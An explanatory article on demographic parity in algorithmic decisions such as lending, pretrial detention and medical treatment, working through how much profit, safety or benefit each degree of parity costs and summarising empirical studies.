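# Trading demographic parity against profit, safety and lives saved: how much parity to enforce, and why

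## What is demographic parity, and what can it conflict with?

Demographic parity is a standard for judging decisions about who receives a benefit or burden, such as a loan, a job, a university place, a hospital bed or detention before trial. A decision rule meets the standard when it selects the same share of every group, whether the groups are men and women or two ethnic groups. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies when automated decisions treat people fairly, also call it independence or statistical parity. Disputes over such standards are older than the field. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test, then showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

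### A lender's decision rule

A lender must decide which applicants to approve without knowing who will repay. A statistical model uses information such as income and credit history to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, called the predicted probability. The lender approves everyone whose predicted probability is above a cut-off, or threshold, and refuses the rest. This is a threshold rule, and the threshold may differ between groups. A threshold rule is one kind of decision rule, which is any procedure that turns what the lender knows about a person into a yes or a no. The applicants are the decision subjects.

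The right cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive web page about lending by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, uses an example in which a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700. An applicant who repays with probability p then earns the bank an average of 300p − 700(1 − p) = 1,000p − 700 dollars. This is positive only if p is above 0.7, so a lender who cares only about money approves applicants with a better than 70% chance of repaying.

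Now divide the applicants into two groups, a and b. The base rate of a group is the share of its members who would in fact repay. Say it is 80% in group a and 50% in group b. Write D=1 for an approval and A for the applicant's group. Demographic parity is the condition

P(D=1 | A=a) = P(D=1 | A=b),

or in words, the probability of approval is the same for a member of either group. The difference between the two sides is the parity gap. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, point out that the condition concerns equal shares and not equal numbers: if 1,000 men and 200 women apply, a lender who approves 600 men and 120 women satisfies it.

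The formula does not include repayment. A company could therefore pick carefully from one group and carelessly from the other and still meet parity, so long as it picks the same percentage of each. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) count this as a serious flaw in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and note that it can happen without malice when a model has little data on one of the groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) add in the textbook chapter *Classification* that the carelessly chosen recruits will do worse on the job, giving their group an undeserved bad track record.

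### Two rival criteria

Most of the other fairness criteria in the literature belong to one of two families, and both bring the outcome back in.

Separation requires equal error rates. Among applicants who would repay, the lender must approve the same share of each group, and likewise among applicants who would default. Sufficiency requires that a score mean the same in each group: of the applicants with a score of 70, the same fraction must repay whether they come from group a or group b. (Calibration is the stricter version, in which a score of 70 means that 70% repay.)

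When base rates differ, a lender cannot in general satisfy any two of parity, separation and sufficiency at once. Suppose the lender satisfies separation by approving, in both groups, 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. In group a, where 80% would repay, the approval rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. In group b, where 50% would repay, it is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. The gap of 21 percentage points equals the difference in base rates (30 points) multiplied by the difference between the two approval rates (0.9 − 0.2). It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the lender approves future defaulters as readily as future repayers, which is no better than approving applicants at random. Sufficiency fails too, because about 95% of approved applicants in group a repay, against 82% in group b.

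Parity and sufficiency also exclude each other. If both groups had the same spread of scores, and each score went with the same repayment rate in both, the groups would have equal overall repayment rates, but their rates differ. Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that when base rates differ, no useful score satisfies any two of the criteria, except that a perfect score satisfies both separation and sufficiency.

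The theorem concerns criteria applied to the same thing, either the score or the decision. In practice, a lender can keep a score that means the same in both groups and still approve equal shares of them by setting a lower cut-off for group b, but an approval then means something different in each group.

The best-known conflict between fairness criteria is between separation and sufficiency, rather than one involving demographic parity. In 2016 the website ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, ProPublica found that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, which is a complaint about separation. The developer replied that the program satisfied sufficiency, because defendants with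 the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that no imperfect score could have met both criteria, given that the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, an article by one of the three, adds that the result also holds when the criteria are only approximately met, and that it applies to human judges as well as software.

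Demographic parity conflicts with separation in data on real credit scores. Barocas and colleagues use 2003 Federal Reserve data on about 174,000 people to work out what a lender would do under each criterion if a bad loan cost six times what a good one earned. With equal approval rates, the false positive rate (the share approved among people who would go on to fall seriously behind on a debt) is more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group.

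Parity is also the only one of the three that a perfect predictor can violate. A lender who could see the future would approve exactly the people who repay, 80% of group a and 50% of group b, and would miss parity by 30 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object to parity for this reason, since perfect foresight "can hardly be considered discriminatory". The objection is good if the recorded outcome is the one that matters and no earlier injustice produced the difference, but neither is safe to assume. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), who are themselves critical of parity, note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model can predict arrests perfectly and still misjudge who commits crimes.

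Some philosophers doubt that the three criteria are competing definitions of the same thing. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that only equal predictive values (a form of sufficiency) are a matter of fair procedure, and that unequal outcomes between groups are a matter of distributive justice, which concerns who should end up with what. If Hinsch is right, the impossibility theorem is not a paradox, because parity and sufficiency address different questions. But a lender still cannot satisfy both with a single set of approvals.

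### Why maximising utility leaves a gap

So far the lender's money has only set the cut-off. To put it on the same footing as fairness one needs a number for how well a rule serves its user, the decision-maker utility. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, build it from four payoffs, one for each combination of decision and outcome. In the lending example these are $300 for a loan repaid, −$700 for a loan lost, and nothing for either kind of refusal. The utility of a rule is its average payoff over the whole population. Writing u with two subscripts for decision and outcome, the best cut-off in general is

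(u₀₀ − u₁₀) / (u₁₁ − u₁₀ + u₀₀ − u₀₁),

which for the lender is 700/1,000, or 70% again. If nothing but utility counts, that one cut-off applies to everyone. The applicant's group does not appear in 1,000p − 700, and a borrower with a 75% chance of repaying is worth the same $50 whichever group they come from.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applies the same argument to pretrial detention, where the goal is to prevent crime rather than make money. It defines utility as the number of violent crimes prevented minus a penalty, c, for each person detained, with c measured in crimes. A court that maximises this utility detains every defendant whose risk of violent crime is above c, regardless of race.

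A single cut-off rarely produces equal selection rates, because the share of a group above, say, 70% depends on how that group's predicted probabilities are spread out. Selection rates usually differ because base rates differ, but they can differ even when base rates are equal. For example, two groups might both repay 60% of the time. The lender has detailed data on group a and can tell that half its members have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 30% chance. It has almost no data on group b, so it predicts a 60% chance for everyone in it. With a 70% cut-off, the lender approves half of group a and nobody in group b. Wattenberg and colleagues built a milder case into their simulation, where "blue" and "orange" applicants are equally likely to repay but a shared cut-off gives the orange group fewer loans.

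Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that "fairness has a cost". A lender that starts from the most profitable rule can move towards parity only by approving people on whom it expects to lose money or refusing people on whom it expects to make money.

### Two conflicts that look alike

Parity can therefore conflict with another fairness criterion or with a goal unrelated to fairness, and people often confuse the two kinds of conflict. Hertweck and Heitz distinguish them by asking whose interests are at stake. Parity, separation and sufficiency are all accounts of what is fair to the decision subjects. A lender might accept that parity is the right account and still object, on its own behalf, that enforcing it would reduce profit too much.

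Either conflict can occur without the other. If defaults cost the bank nothing, it would approve every applicant, so profit and parity would not conflict, but the theorem about scores and base rates would still hold. If both groups have a base rate of 60%, as in the example above, the theorem no longer applies, but closing the gap still costs money.

Demographic parity's conflicts with other fairness criteria are easy to confuse with its conflicts with goals such as profit, because the same rule often competes with parity in both cases. Barocas and colleagues explain that a lender that predicts as well as it can will often satisfy sufficiency, at least roughly, without trying to. If it then applies the single most profitable cut-off to everyone, it also holds everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend that practice mainly on grounds of equity, arguing that similarly risky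 people should get similar treatment. They allow exceptions, for instance where different lending standards would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. A bank that refuses to lower its cut-off for one group may therefore be defending equal treatment or its profits, and the two defences need different answers. They can also support different rules. In a simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, the same credit score corresponds to different chances of repayment in the two groups, and the most profitable policy requires a higher score from blue applicants than from orange ones.

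### Full and partial enforcement

Philosophers have written much less about parity's conflict with outside goals than about the conflict among fairness criteria. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) mention it in a single sentence of *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, which is mainly about the moral reasons for wanting parity. They say that a decision maker may enforce parity fully or partially, and might choose partial enforcement to serve business interests or a utilitarian moral goal such as saving as many lives as possible. They do not say how far either reason should limit parity.

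Full enforcement brings the parity gap to zero. Partial enforcement narrows the gap and stops short of closing it, because closing it would cost too much of something else. Barocas and colleagues give the usual way to write this down, with an allowance ε:

P(D=1 | A=a) ≥ P(D=1 | A=b) − ε.

If ε is zero and the condition also holds with the groups swapped, the result is full parity. If ε is 0.1, a lender who approves 60% of one group must approve at least 50% of the other. One can instead limit the ratio of the two rates, as the four-fifths rule of thumb in US employment law does. The definition works mathematically for any ε, so the reasons for choosing a particular value have to come from outside the mathematics.

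Those reasons depend on what parity conflicts with, and the sentence from Hertweck and colleagues covers very different things. They call saving lives a moral goal but do not call business interests one. When a bank gives up profit for parity, the loss falls first on the bank and its owners, who are not among the people it is deciding about. When a court gives up public safety, the loss falls on the people whom released defendants go on to harm. Being selected is also a burden in that case, so parity equalises the share of each group that loses its liberty. When a hospital gives up lives, the loss falls on the patients it is deciding about, some of whom may belong to the group that parity was supposed to help. Hertweck and Heitz mention a medical example in which equal treatment rates might harm the group that is already worse off.

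The same formula gives the best rule whether the four payoffs are measured in dollars, crimes or deaths, but these outcomes need not carry the same weight against parity. Someone could reasonably think that a bank should close its gap even at considerable expense, but that a hospital should not let one more patient die to close a gap of the same size.

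## How can demographic parity be enforced in part, and what does each step cost?

A decision maker who wants to narrow a parity gap without closing it needs to know how much they would lose with each step. This can be calculated exactly in a simple lending example. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, half from group a and half from group b. The lender accurately predicts each applicant's probability of repayment. These probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group a and from 0 to 0.8 in group b. The lender gains 1 unit (say, $1,000) on each repaid loan and loses 1 unit on each default.

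An applicant with probability p is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the most profitable cut-off is 0.5. At that cut-off the lender approves 50% of group a and 37.5% of group b (the applicants with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8), so the parity gap is 12.5 percentage points. The lender's average utility is 0.181 per applicant, or about $1.81 million in all.

### Caps, ratios and penalties

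The lender can cap the gap or require a minimum ratio between the two approval rates, such as 0.8, and then choose the most profitable rule that complies. Or it can leave the size of the gap open and charge itself for it, by choosing the rule that maximises

utility − λ × |parity gap|,

where λ (lambda) is a penalty per unit of gap. With λ at zero the lender ignores parity, and with a large enough λ it enforces parity in full.

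The same decisions can satisfy a cap on the gap between two groups' rates but fail a minimum ratio, or the reverse. If an employer hires 2% of one group and none of another, the gap is two points and a 5-point cap allows it, but the ratio is zero. A cap is therefore a weak safeguard where places are scarce. If a college admits 90% of one group and 72% of another, it meets the 0.8 ratio with a gap of 18 points. The ratio also depends on whether one counts admissions or rejections. The same college rejects 10% and 28%, and the ratio of those rates is about 0.36, whereas the gap is always the same for rejections as for admissions.

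### Why the best rule is a separate cut-off for each group

With a capped gap, a minimum ratio or a penalty, the most profitable rule uses one cut-off for group a and another for group b. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this for full parity. Later the same year, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) proved it for a capped gap and for a minimum ratio in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*

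The idea of the proof is short. Suppose the best rule approves 47% of group a and 41% of group b. Parity, full or partial, depends only on those two percentages, so the lender may fill them with whomever it likes. If it approved someone with a 60% chance of repaying and refused someone in the same group with a 70% chance, it could swap the two, leave both approval rates unchanged and earn more. Once no such swap remains, everyone approved in a group ranks above everyone refused in it, which is what a cut-off means. The lender then only has to choose the two percentages. (The proof assumes that scores do not come in lumps, so that no large block of applicants ties at the cut-off.)

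Lipton and colleagues also describe the cheapest way to move from the shared cut-off towards parity. The lender approves the strongest of the refused applicants in group b and refuses the weakest of the approved applicants in group a. In the example, the lender loses least by moving both cut-offs the same distance x, to 0.5 + x for group a and 0.5 − x for group b, because the last person refused in one group then costs it as much as the last person approved in the other. This lowers group a's approval rate by x and raises group b's by 1.25x, because group b's members are spread over a shorter range. Full parity therefore requires 2.25x = 0.125, so x = 0.056.

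Each person whose decision changes is worth between 0 and 2x to the lender, or x on average. The lender therefore loses x² per member of group a and 1.25x² per member of group b. The average loss is 1.125x², or 0.0035 per applicant, which is 1.9% of the lender's utility. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

| Rule | Cut-offs (a, b) | Approved (a, b) | Gap in points | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
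| No constraint | 0.500, 0.500 | 50.0%, 37.5% | 12.5 | none |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.511, 0.487 | 48.9%, 39.2% | 9.8 | 0.1% |
| Half the gap closed | 0.528, 0.472 | 47.2%, 41.0% | 6.25 | 0.5% |
| Full parity | 0.556, 0.444 | 44.4%, 44.4% | 0 | 1.9% |

### The exchange rate between profit and parity

Each of these rules lies on a Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules for which no other rule does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The ratio rule's frontier measures parity by the ratio instead of the gap. A slightly different pair of cut-offs would produce the same 9.8-point gap while giving up very slightly less on the other goal.

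The slope of the frontier at the chosen point is the rate at which the lender gives up utility as the gap narrows further. In the example, narrowing the gap by c lowers utility by c²/4.5 in total, so the slope is 2c/4.5. It is zero at the start, 0.028 when half the gap is closed and 0.056 at full parity. A lender that sets λ at 0.028 therefore stops halfway, and one that sets it at 0.056 or more closes the gap completely. With 10,000 applicants, a λ of 0.028 means that the lender will pay about $2,800 to narrow the gap by one percentage point.

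A lender that caps its gap at 6.25 points therefore accepts a price of $2,800 per point, even if no one there has calculated it. With a penalty, the lender instead sets the price first and then finds out how large a gap remains.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, prove that every rule on the frontier is the best rule for some λ, again assuming no lumps. They also assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, as in the example. Each group's cut-off then moves from 0.5 by λ divided by twice the group's share of the population. With two groups of equal size, the shift is λ itself, so a penalty of 0.028 gives cut-offs of 0.528 and 0.472, as in the table.

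When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's cut-off moves further. If group b made up a tenth of the applicants, full parity would put the cut-offs at 0.510 and 0.408, and would reduce utility by about 0.5% instead of 1.9%. The same formula appears in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), whose method lets a decision maker adjust enforcement after training a model, without retraining.

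### Why the first steps are cheap

Closing half the gap costs the lender a quarter as much as closing all of it. The first percentage point of the gap costs about $220 to close, and the last costs about $5,300.

This is not a quirk of the example. At the most profitable cut-off the marginal applicant is worth nothing to the lender, since a 50% chance of gaining 1 and a 50% chance of losing 1 cancel out. A small move of the cut-off changes decisions only about people on whom the lender was nearly indifferent. Moving it twice as far affects about twice as many people and costs about twice as much for each, so the total is four times as large. For equal groups and these payoffs, the cost of closing c of the gap is roughly

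c² / (2(f_a + f_b)),

where f_a and f_b measure how densely each group's members are packed around the cut-off (1 and 1.25 in the example). Parity is cheap where many people sit near the cut-off and expensive where few do.

Limiting the number of loans barely changes the cost of parity. If the lender can make only the 4,375 loans it makes now, each extra approval in group b requires a refusal in group a, but the first swaps are between people with almost the same chance of repaying. Full parity still costs about 1.9%.

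A similar law holds when the decision is a number, such as a credit limit, and parity requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) measures accuracy loss as the average squared departure from the best prediction, and unfairness as a squared distance between the groups' distributions. Keeping a share α of the original unfairness results in (1 − √α)² of the accuracy loss under full parity. Halving the unfairness therefore results in less than 9% of that loss, compared with 25% for the lender. The figure is lower only because the unfairness measure is squared. Halving the distance itself leaves a quarter of the squared distance and results in exactly 25% of the loss. The best partly fair prediction is a weighted average of the unconstrained prediction and the fully fair one.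 *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) treats the same kind of problem by capping the distance between every pair of groups.

This is a good argument for partial enforcement. A lender that hesitates over the cost of full parity can often get half of it for a quarter of the money. The argument against doing nothing is just as good, because anyone who puts any value on each point of parity should be willing to take a step that costs almost nothing.

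The argument does not determine how much of the gap to close. A lender might well consider 1.9% of its profit a fair price for closing it completely. The choice also depends on how the harm grows with the size of the gap. If every point is equally bad, a high enough λ closes the gap completely. If the harm grows with the square of the gap, no value of λ justifies closing it completely, because the last small part does almost no harm and is the most expensive to remove.

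The square law fails when many people share the same score. The lender in the earlier example earns $300 on a loan that is repaid and loses $700 on one that isn't. If it knows so little about group b that it gives everyone there a 60% chance of repaying, which is below its cut-off, it must approve people in group b at an expected loss of $100 each to narrow the gap. Refusing the good applicants in group a, who have a 90% chance of repaying, would cost more, at $200 each. Since every approval in group b costs the same, closing half the gap costs half as much as closing all of it.

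In that case a penalty can no longer close just part of the gap. With equal groups, any λ below $50 per applicant leaves the whole gap in place and any λ above $50 closes it. A lender that wants to close only part of the gap has to use a cap and draw lots among group b's identical applicants. Real scores with only a few levels, such as COMPAS with its ten, can behave the same way.

The law also assumes that the lender starts on the frontier. A lender with a poorly designed rule may be able to narrow its gap and raise its profit at the same time. Finding out how often that happens, and how steep the frontier is in practice, requires real data.

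### Who bears the cost

In the example, full parity hurts some applicants as well as the lender. The lender now refuses applicants in group a whose chance of repaying is between 0.5 and 0.556, about 280 people out of 5,000. About 350 people in group b, with chances between 0.444 and 0.5, get loans that the lender would otherwise have refused. Everyone else gets the same decision as before.

Under the square law, closing half the gap instead of all of it spares the lender three quarters of its loss, but only halves the number of applicants in group a who lose loans, from 280 to about 140. The lender loses little on each of these applicants because it was nearly indifferent about lending to them, but the loan still matters to the applicant.

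The new loans also may not benefit everyone who gets them. Slightly more than half of the 350 newly approved borrowers in group b will default. If defaulting leaves them worse off than a refusal would have, equal approval rates overstate the group's gain.

The lender could leave group a's cut-off at 0.5 and lower group b's to 0.4, which would give both groups an approval rate of 50% without affecting group a. This rule is off the frontier because it would reduce the lender's utility by 3.4% instead of 1.9%, but the lender would bear the loss instead of the applicants. The frontier takes into account only the lender's utility and the gap, so someone who also cares about the 280 applicants has a reason to prefer this rule.

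A lender may also be unwilling, or legally unable, to apply different cut-offs to different groups. Some methods avoid this by using group membership to train a model but not to apply it. Lipton and colleagues prove that such a method can never be more accurate than separate cut-offs with the same selection rates, and they show that it can favour or reject people because of irrelevant traits. In a simulated hiring dataset, past employers had hired on work experience alone, and women had less experience but longer hair on average. The group-blind method nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience would not otherwise have been enough.

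They found a milder version in records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past bias by turning a quarter of the women's admissions into rejections. The group-blind method then rejected 43 students whom an unconstrained model would have admitted, including five women whose profiles resembled the men's. At the same accuracy, separate cut-offs achieved a slightly higher ratio of admission rates, 78.3% against 77.6%, and they could reach almost 100% for less than a 1% drop in accuracy. The stronger argument for separate cut-offs is that they never pass over a better-scoring woman for a worse-scoring one.

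### Scores that favour people less likely to succeed

Wilms and Heitz extend the threshold theorem to any single fairness score that depends on how much the decision benefits each group on average, and their version covers any degree of enforcement. They present partial enforcement as new, but Lipton and colleagues had already dealt with it for the gap and the ratio. Their theorem adds a much wider range of scores. Across this range, the best rule still gives each group one cut-off, but the cut-off may be a maximum, an unwelcome result because the decision maker then selects the people below it.

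One of their simulations shows how this can happen. A treatment is worth +1 to a patient with a disease and, because of side effects, −1 to a patient without it. For the decision maker, such as a hospital, treating a sick patient is worth +1 and treating a healthy one −0.5. Fairness here means equal average benefit in the two groups rather than equal treatment rates.

Suppose the hospital wants to lower the better-off group's average benefit with the least loss of utility. Refusing a patient who certainly has the disease removes 1 unit of benefit and 1 unit of the hospital's utility. Refusing one with a 60% chance of having it removes only 0.2 units of benefit but 0.4 of utility, which is twice as much utility lost per unit of benefit. Treating someone with a 20% chance, who will probably be harmed, removes 0.6 units of benefit and only 0.2 of utility. The hospital therefore loses the least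 utility by treating the people least likely to be sick and turning away those most likely to be. In the simulation, ordinary minimum cut-offs on the chance of disease were best as long as the hospital tolerated a difference in average benefit of more than about 0.18. Below that, the best rule set a maximum chance of disease for treatment in one group.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, had found the same thing for equal predictive values, which require approved people to repay at the same rate in each group. In the lending example, 75% of approved applicants repay in group a and 65% in group b. A lender can remove such a difference by rejecting the stronger group's best applicants, and for some populations and payoffs that is the most profitable way to do it.

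Demographic parity never makes it more profitable to refuse a stronger applicant than a weaker one from the same group. Each approval adds exactly one to the group's count, whatever the applicant's chance of repaying, so refusing the stronger applicant brings the lender no closer to parity. The swap in the proof therefore always favours the person more likely to repay. Hardt and colleagues are still right that parity permits careless selection, but a lender that enforces parity as profitably as it can has no reason to select that way.

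The same theorem explains why the frontier does not depend on how the lender trains the model. Any decision rule, from a paper checklist to a neural network, approves some share of the applicants at each level of probability in each group, and those shares determine both the lender's utility and the gap. A training method can therefore fall short of the frontier but cannot get past it. The lender can get past it with better information, such as more useful data about group b, which changes the spread of predicted probabilities and so moves the frontier.

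Wilms and Heitz tried this on US census records, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression to 5,000 records and tested 100 × 100 pairs of cut-offs on 40,222 others. They compared the results with an algorithm by Liu and Vicente that optimises accuracy and parity together during training and has no access to the sensitive attribute. The plain cut-offs did better. Part of their lead was unrelated to group membership, since they were also ahead when only accuracy counted and the best cut-off was the same for both groups. The algorithm's own cut-offs were blurred. When it had to narrow the gap, it also used other features to apply roughly group-specific cut-offs. This is one dataset, and Wilms and Heitz call the observation anecdotal, but it suggests that withholding group membership from a model does not prevent it from applying group-specific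 cut-offs.

### Meeting several criteria in part

The impossibility results rule out meeting two criteria in full, but leave open whether a lender can improve on both at once. Hertweck and Räz (2022), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, studied this by measuring each violation as an amount of information. The parity violation is how much a person's prediction reveals about their group, which is zero when parity holds. This quantity is one of the terms of the separation violation, but not of the sufficiency violation. They therefore expected parity and separation to improve together.

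Researchers trained logistic regressions on three standard datasets, covering income, credit and reoffending, and penalised violations of one fairness criterion at a time (parity, separation or sufficiency). Penalising violations of parity also improved separation, and vice versa. Penalising violations of separation did not improve sufficiency, or vice versa, apart from one improvement in the credit data. The parity and separation penalties lowered accuracy by similar amounts, while the sufficiency penalty had little effect on it.

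The lending example shows the same pattern, with a complication. The table gives group a's rate minus group b's, in percentage points.

| Difference in | No constraint | Half the gap closed | Full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 14.1 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Approval rate among people who would default | 3.1 | −2.5 | −8.2 |
| Repayment rate among approved people | 10.0 | 12.8 | 15.6 |

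Separation requires the second and third rows to be zero, and closing half the parity gap brings both closer to zero. Closing all of it removes the difference among people who would repay, but makes the lender markedly more lenient towards future defaulters in group b. The last row, which concerns sufficiency, gets steadily worse. A lender that cares about both parity and separation therefore has a reason to stop part-way, even if it doesn't care about profit.

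*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) lets a designer set a separate tolerance for each of several criteria at once. Separate cut-offs remain optimal for a broad family of such constraints, which Wilms and Heitz's single-score theorem does not cover. Neither result shows what a partly met criterion is worth, and Hertweck and Räz leave that question open. They know that a lower number means a better fit to the criterion, but not what moral meaning to give the values between perfect fairness and its complete absence.

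### Enforcing parity over part of the score range

So far, partial enforcement has meant tolerating some gap at the cut-off, but it can also mean enforcing parity among only some applicants. In *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider scores that a person or a later process uses to make a decision, as in school admissions. Full parity would require the whole distribution of scores to match across groups. They argue that the match matters mainly near the admission line, because applicants with very high scores get in regardless and those with very low scores are rejected regardless.

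Their method ranks people within their own group and picks a band, such as those between the top 5% and the top 30%. Within the band, every group must have the same distribution of scores, up to a chosen tolerance. Outside the band, scores may differ between groups. For users who have no band in mind, they suggest the one where an unconstrained model is most unfair, among bands that include the historical admission rate.

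On three datasets, He and colleagues' method was more accurate than four alternatives at every level of fairness within the band. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the alternatives were designed to enforce other definitions of fairness, but all were scored on the definition used by He and colleagues. On a looser version of the measure, calculated only at a fixed cut-off, their method was more accurate at every level of fairness on one dataset, but only at high levels on the other two. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) takes a related approach, requiring equal shares only at chosen score levels.

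Restricting parity to a band of scores makes sense if the admission line will stay inside it. If the school later doubles its intake, the line may move outside the band, where scores have not been equalised. The restriction also depends on people far below the line belonging there. When the data understate one group's abilities, some of its members may have very low scores because of this, and a rule that equalises scores only near the line will leave theirs unchanged.

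## How much profit, job performance or public safety does parity cost in practice?

In the worked example, full parity lowered the lender's utility by 1.9%. Studies of real records estimate that the losses from parity, or from criteria close to it, range from almost nothing to more than a third.

### Lending

Hardt and colleagues produced the best-known estimate in 2016, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so one bad loan wipes out the earnings of about four and a half good ones. They calculated the most profitable score cut-offs for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white applicants under several rules. The table compares the profit under each rule with the profit the lender would make if it could set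 every group's cut-off freely.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity (equal approval rates among people who would repay) | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds (another name for separation) | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Demographic parity cut profit by 30%, more than four times as much as equal opportunity did. Among applicants who would repay, Black applicants had much more trouble getting a loan than others under a single cut-off, but less trouble than others under parity.

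The 82% is an assumption, not a figure from any bank's accounts. It also refers to default on any debt. At the same score, only about 2% of people default on a given new loan, so a real lender's losses could be quite different. Hardt and colleagues measured only full parity. If the square law held over a change that large, closing half of each gap would cost about 7.5% of profit, roughly as much as equal opportunity does.

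In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) tested eight published methods on seven sets of loan records, each covering 1,000 to 307,511 borrowers. They compared applicants under 25 with older ones and estimated profit per euro lent. Six of the methods narrowed the parity gap on average.

| Method | How it works | Gap closed | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain decisions in the disadvantaged group's favour | 75% | 31% |
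| Reweighting | Gives some training records more weight than others | 66% | 23% |
| Equalised odds processor | Picks cut-offs that equalise error rates | 26% | 60% |
| Prejudice remover | Penalises the model for predictions linked to age group | 12% | 4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains a second model to guess the age group, and the first to defeat it | 9% | 14% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters the data so that the groups look more alike | 5% | 11% |

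For each percent of the gap between groups that it closed, a lender gave up about a third of a percent of its profit with reweighting and two percent with the disparate impact remover. The other two methods lowered profit and widened the gap. Much of the measured cost therefore comes from poor methods and would disappear with a better one.

The first steps toward parity also cost more with all of these methods than the square law implies. The prejudice remover closed 12% of the gap and lost 4% of profit. Under the square law, a lender on the frontier should lose less than 1% of profit by closing 12% of the gap, even if closing all of it would cost 40%.

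Kozodoi and colleagues also pooled all their trained models and kept only the best. Using these models, a lender could bring the difference in error rates between the age groups below 0.2 by giving up 4.9% of its profit on average, but removing the difference altogether took more than 35%. Both figures are for separation, but they are probably a rough guide to parity too, since models that did well on one nearly always did well on the other. They are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best models by their results on the test data, which a lender cannot do in advance.

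*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (Bansal, 2025) shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. In its simulation, applicants paid 10% interest and a default was assumed to cost the lender 70% of the loan. Every model lost money. The loss was $180,000 with no fairness constraint, $398,000 with parity between men and women, and $450,000 with parity between two racial groups. A model that left out race and gender lost the least, $154,000.

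On those terms, a loan pays only if the applicant has at least an 87.5% chance of repaying. The unconstrained model lost 9.2% of the money it lent, which implies that only about 76% of that money went to people who repaid. Its cut-off was far too low, and a lender that refused everyone would have done better than any of the models. Dividing each model's total loss by its percentage loss gives the amount it lent: about $2.0 million without constraints, $2.7 million with racial parity, $3.0 million with gender parity, and $1.8 million with race and gender left out. Models that lent more generally lost more. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much of the losses came from parity and how much from lending too freely. Leaving out race and gender appeared to work best, but that may only be because this model lent the least.

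Bansal's results are still useful for showing that parity in one grouping can widen the gap in another. Equalising approval rates by race widened the gap between men and women from 7.4 to 10.6 percentage points, and equalising them by gender widened the racial gap from 8.2 to 12.6. No model in the main comparison met the four-fifths rule for both race and gender. A lender that cares about several groupings has to constrain them together, and a cost estimate for only one understates the total cost.

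### When parity harms the group it is meant to help

Defaults hurt borrowers as well as lenders. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this as a change in the borrower's credit score. In their simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. Someone who repays with probability p gains 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150 points on average, which is positive only if p is above two thirds.

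A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan makes a profit on average only when the probability of repayment, p, is above 80%. This cutoff is stricter than the borrower's own interest requires. As long as that holds, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average credit score, because everyone it approves can expect their score to rise.

Suppose the bank now lends to more and more of the disadvantaged group. The group's average score rises at first, since the next borrower in line still has a better than two-thirds chance of repaying. After that point each new loan lowers the average, and eventually the group is worse off than if the bank had lent it nothing. Liu and colleagues prove that parity pushes the bank that far under two conditions:

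- The group's average score would fall if the bank lent to it at the rate it would freely choose for the other group.
- The group is a small enough share of the population.

Group size matters because the way to close a gap in approval rates that loses the bank the least profit is to move the smaller group's cut-off further. A very small group therefore ends up with nearly the approval rate the bank chose for the large one.

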